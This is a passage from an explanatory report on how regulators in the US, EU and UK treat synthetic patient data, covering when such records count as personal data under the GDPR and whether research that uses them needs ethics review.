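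One product of this work is T-SYNTH, a set of simulated 3D breast images with masses of 5, 7 or 9 millimetres in radius. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* lists it for training AI models or testing them "comparatively". Limiting tests to comparisons is sensible because simulated masses can show that one model finds small masses more often than another, but not how many cancers either would find in a clinic. A company that wants firmer assurance can ask the FDA to qualify a development tool for a particular use, which requires scientific evidence for that use.

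The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI mentions synthetic data as an emerging tool but, as Baschet and colleagues point out, sets no criteria for using them as stand-alone evidence. The agency's favourable opinions cover two narrower methods, neither of which adds generated individuals to a comparison. One is PROCOVA, whose digital twins never count as participants, and the other, covered by a draft opinion, is the use of control rats from past studies. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, but these are very general.

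EU device rules may become more open to computer simulation. MedCity News (2026) reports that a December 2025 proposal to simplify the rules acknowledges a role for simulation in showing that a device is safe and works. The AI Act sets requirements for the training data of high-risk medical AI, and Declerck and colleagues expect these may bring more scrutiny of synthetic data. The EU has since delayed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

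In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supplies synthetic patient records through its research service, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink. The records are based on GP data and include sets on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Tucker, Wang and colleagues described the method in 2020 as a way to assess machine-learning software for health care. Developers can use the records to build and compare models, but supplying them doesn't commit the MHRA to approving a device based on the results.

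### When EU law treats synthetic records as personal data

The GDPR has no special category for synthetic records. Those a hospital creates are personal data if they relate to someone who can reasonably be identified, which depends largely on how it made them.

| What the hospital shares | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| Simulated patients based only on published statistics | No |
| Real records with some values replaced | Usually |
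| Records from a generator fitted to real patients | Only if someone could reasonably identify a patient and learn about them |
| The generator itself | The same test applies |

Fitting the generator uses patients' data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for that step even if the output is anonymous.

If the hospital sent the university its generator instead of a table, the generator would have to meet a strict standard to count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said in December 2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting those data out of it, whether by deliberate extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

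Whether data are personal can also depend on who has them. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in them but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. By the same reasoning, our synthetic table might be anonymous at the university. That argument would be much weaker if the university put the table online, where a patient's neighbours could examine it.

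There is no agreed numerical threshold for deciding whether a synthetic table is anonymous or still personal data. One cancer team in Castagno's audit said a main barrier to sharing was the lack of an agreed limit on how many synthetic records can exactly match real patients. Our hospital's lawyers would have reason to be strict, because a patient's presence in its source data is enough to reveal their diagnosis. Declerck and colleagues suggest common interpretations of the rules or a certification scheme, either of which would help hospitals that now decide case by case.

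Cofone and colleagues argue that the law should focus on the risks of using data rather than on whether the data are real or synthetic. This is better than a blanket exemption for synthetic data, because that label covers both a simulation that never involved a patient and a near-copy of someone's record.

### Whether research on synthetic patients needs ethics review

*Nature* reported in September 2025 that some medical institutions in Canada, the US and Italy let researchers use synthetic patient data without the usual ethics review. One of them is Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis.

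The legal argument for allowing research on synthetic data without ethics review is fairly strong in the US. Federal rules require review for research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or obtain identifiable private information about. If a synthetic table identifies nobody, a researcher who uses only that table is not studying human subjects. Review boards commonly exempt research on anonymous data for the same reason.

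Supporters also want to save time. Baschet and colleagues cite a case in which synthetic data cut the setup time for a cardiovascular data platform from 18 months to one, but they caution that evidence on typical savings is limited. A spine surgery study in Castagno's audit described not needing ethics approval as a benefit of synthetic data.

That study also illustrates a weakness of the waivers. The researchers found small but significant errors in rare categories, and outsiders can't fully examine the commercial software that made the data because its method is proprietary. The software creates datasets of at least 200 patients, which gives some protection, but our hospital has only 45 in its source data.

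A waiver rests on the assumption that the table identifies nobody, which someone has to test and which may be false for a rare disease. Patients may also object to the use of their records to fit the generator. Research can also harm people who aren't in the data. Cofone and colleagues discuss harms from inferences about groups, which would include an insurer raising prices for everyone with a disease because of a pattern in a synthetic table. Ethics review wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since under US rules boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

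A reasonable compromise is for a board to review the generator and its privacy tests once, then let researchers use the approved table without applying again for each study. For a hospital with 60,000 patients, this could save a lot of work at little risk. Our hospital would save less, because its researchers would still need permission to test the model on the 15 real patients and on the 30 at the clinic abroad.
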